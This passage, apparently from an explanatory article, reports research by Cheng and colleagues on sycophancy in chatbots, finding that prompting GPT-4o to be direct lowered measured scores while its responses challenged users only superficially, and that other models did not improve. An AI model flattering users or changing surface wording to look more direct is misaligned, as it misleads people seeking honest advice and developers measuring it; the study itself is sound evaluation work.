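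Telling a trained model to be direct is easier than retraining it, but seems to change its wording more than its substance. Cheng and colleagues added instructions to GPT-4o's prompts that opposed each of the behaviours they measured, and all the scores fell. But when they read the responses, they found that the model often challenged people's assumptions only superficially, without the useful objections that human advisers had made. In a separate test, they asked models whether people describing a dispute on Reddit were in the wrong. Asking for direct advice, "even if critical", raised GPT-4o's agreement with the Reddit verdicts from 72% to 75%, but none of the methods they tried improved Claude's or Gemini's overall performance. A developer who measured only hedging could therefore conclude that a model had become more direct when it had mostly dropped words like "might".
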